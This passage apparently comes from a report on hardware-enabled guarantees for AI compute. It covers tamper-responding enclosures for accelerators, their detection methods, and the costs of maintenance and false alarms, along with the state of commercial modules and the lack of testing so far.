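A tamper-responding enclosure makes each extraction riskier, because an attacker who triggers it loses the key and perhaps the chip. The FlexHEG design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) separates the tamper-detection circuit from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

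O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways of detecting an intrusion. One is a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls, whose electrical properties would change if someone cut it. The other is a small transmitter that would fill the enclosure with radio waves, so that changes in their reflections would indicate an intrusion. The enclosure could respond by erasing keys, blowing fuses or physically destroying the die.

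These systems need power, so an attacker could wait until the chip was unplugged. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries or continuous power, even during shipping. An enclosure that derives its key from its own structure needs no battery, since damage changes the key whether or not the power is on. But Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in something closer to milliseconds. They would combine the two.

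Heat is a problem because anything that carries it away from the accelerator has to pass through the protected boundary. Petrie and Aarne want a design that works with both air and liquid cooling.

Maintenance may be harder to reconcile with security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* uses Meta's experience of training its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have about five failures a day:

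10,000 × 24 / 50,000 = 4.8

Only some failures would require opening an enclosure, but each of those would need a trusted technician or a replacement unit. The enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. A larger enclosure protects more of the connections between components, but each repair also exposes more of them.

False alarms could be even more expensive. Suppose each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, so that a cluster of 10,000 had nearly three a day. If every alarm permanently disabled a chip, the owner would lose a tenth of the cluster each year, or $30 million of hardware at the assumed price. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2%, or about 5% if regulations required it. Enclosures that destroy chips would therefore need a far lower rate of false alarms than this. The rate could be higher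 if an alarm only erased a replaceable key.

Commercial products show that strong enclosures are possible for smaller devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale with a FIPS 140 level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public attack that had broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. It is unclear how well the newer ones would resist an attack by a state, because the manufacturers publish little about their defences. All four are security modules, and adapting their enclosures to accelerators would mean handling much more heat.

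Progress on accelerators themselves has been limited. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, but it tests a way of monitoring the chip, not an enclosure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* both cite TamperSec, a project to protect AI hardware from physical tampering, but neither gives results from an attack on one of its enclosures. According to Ansari, nobody had tested FlexHEG or the embedded off-switch against physical attack as of April 2026 either. Without such tests, nobody can say which row of the cost table is most accurate.
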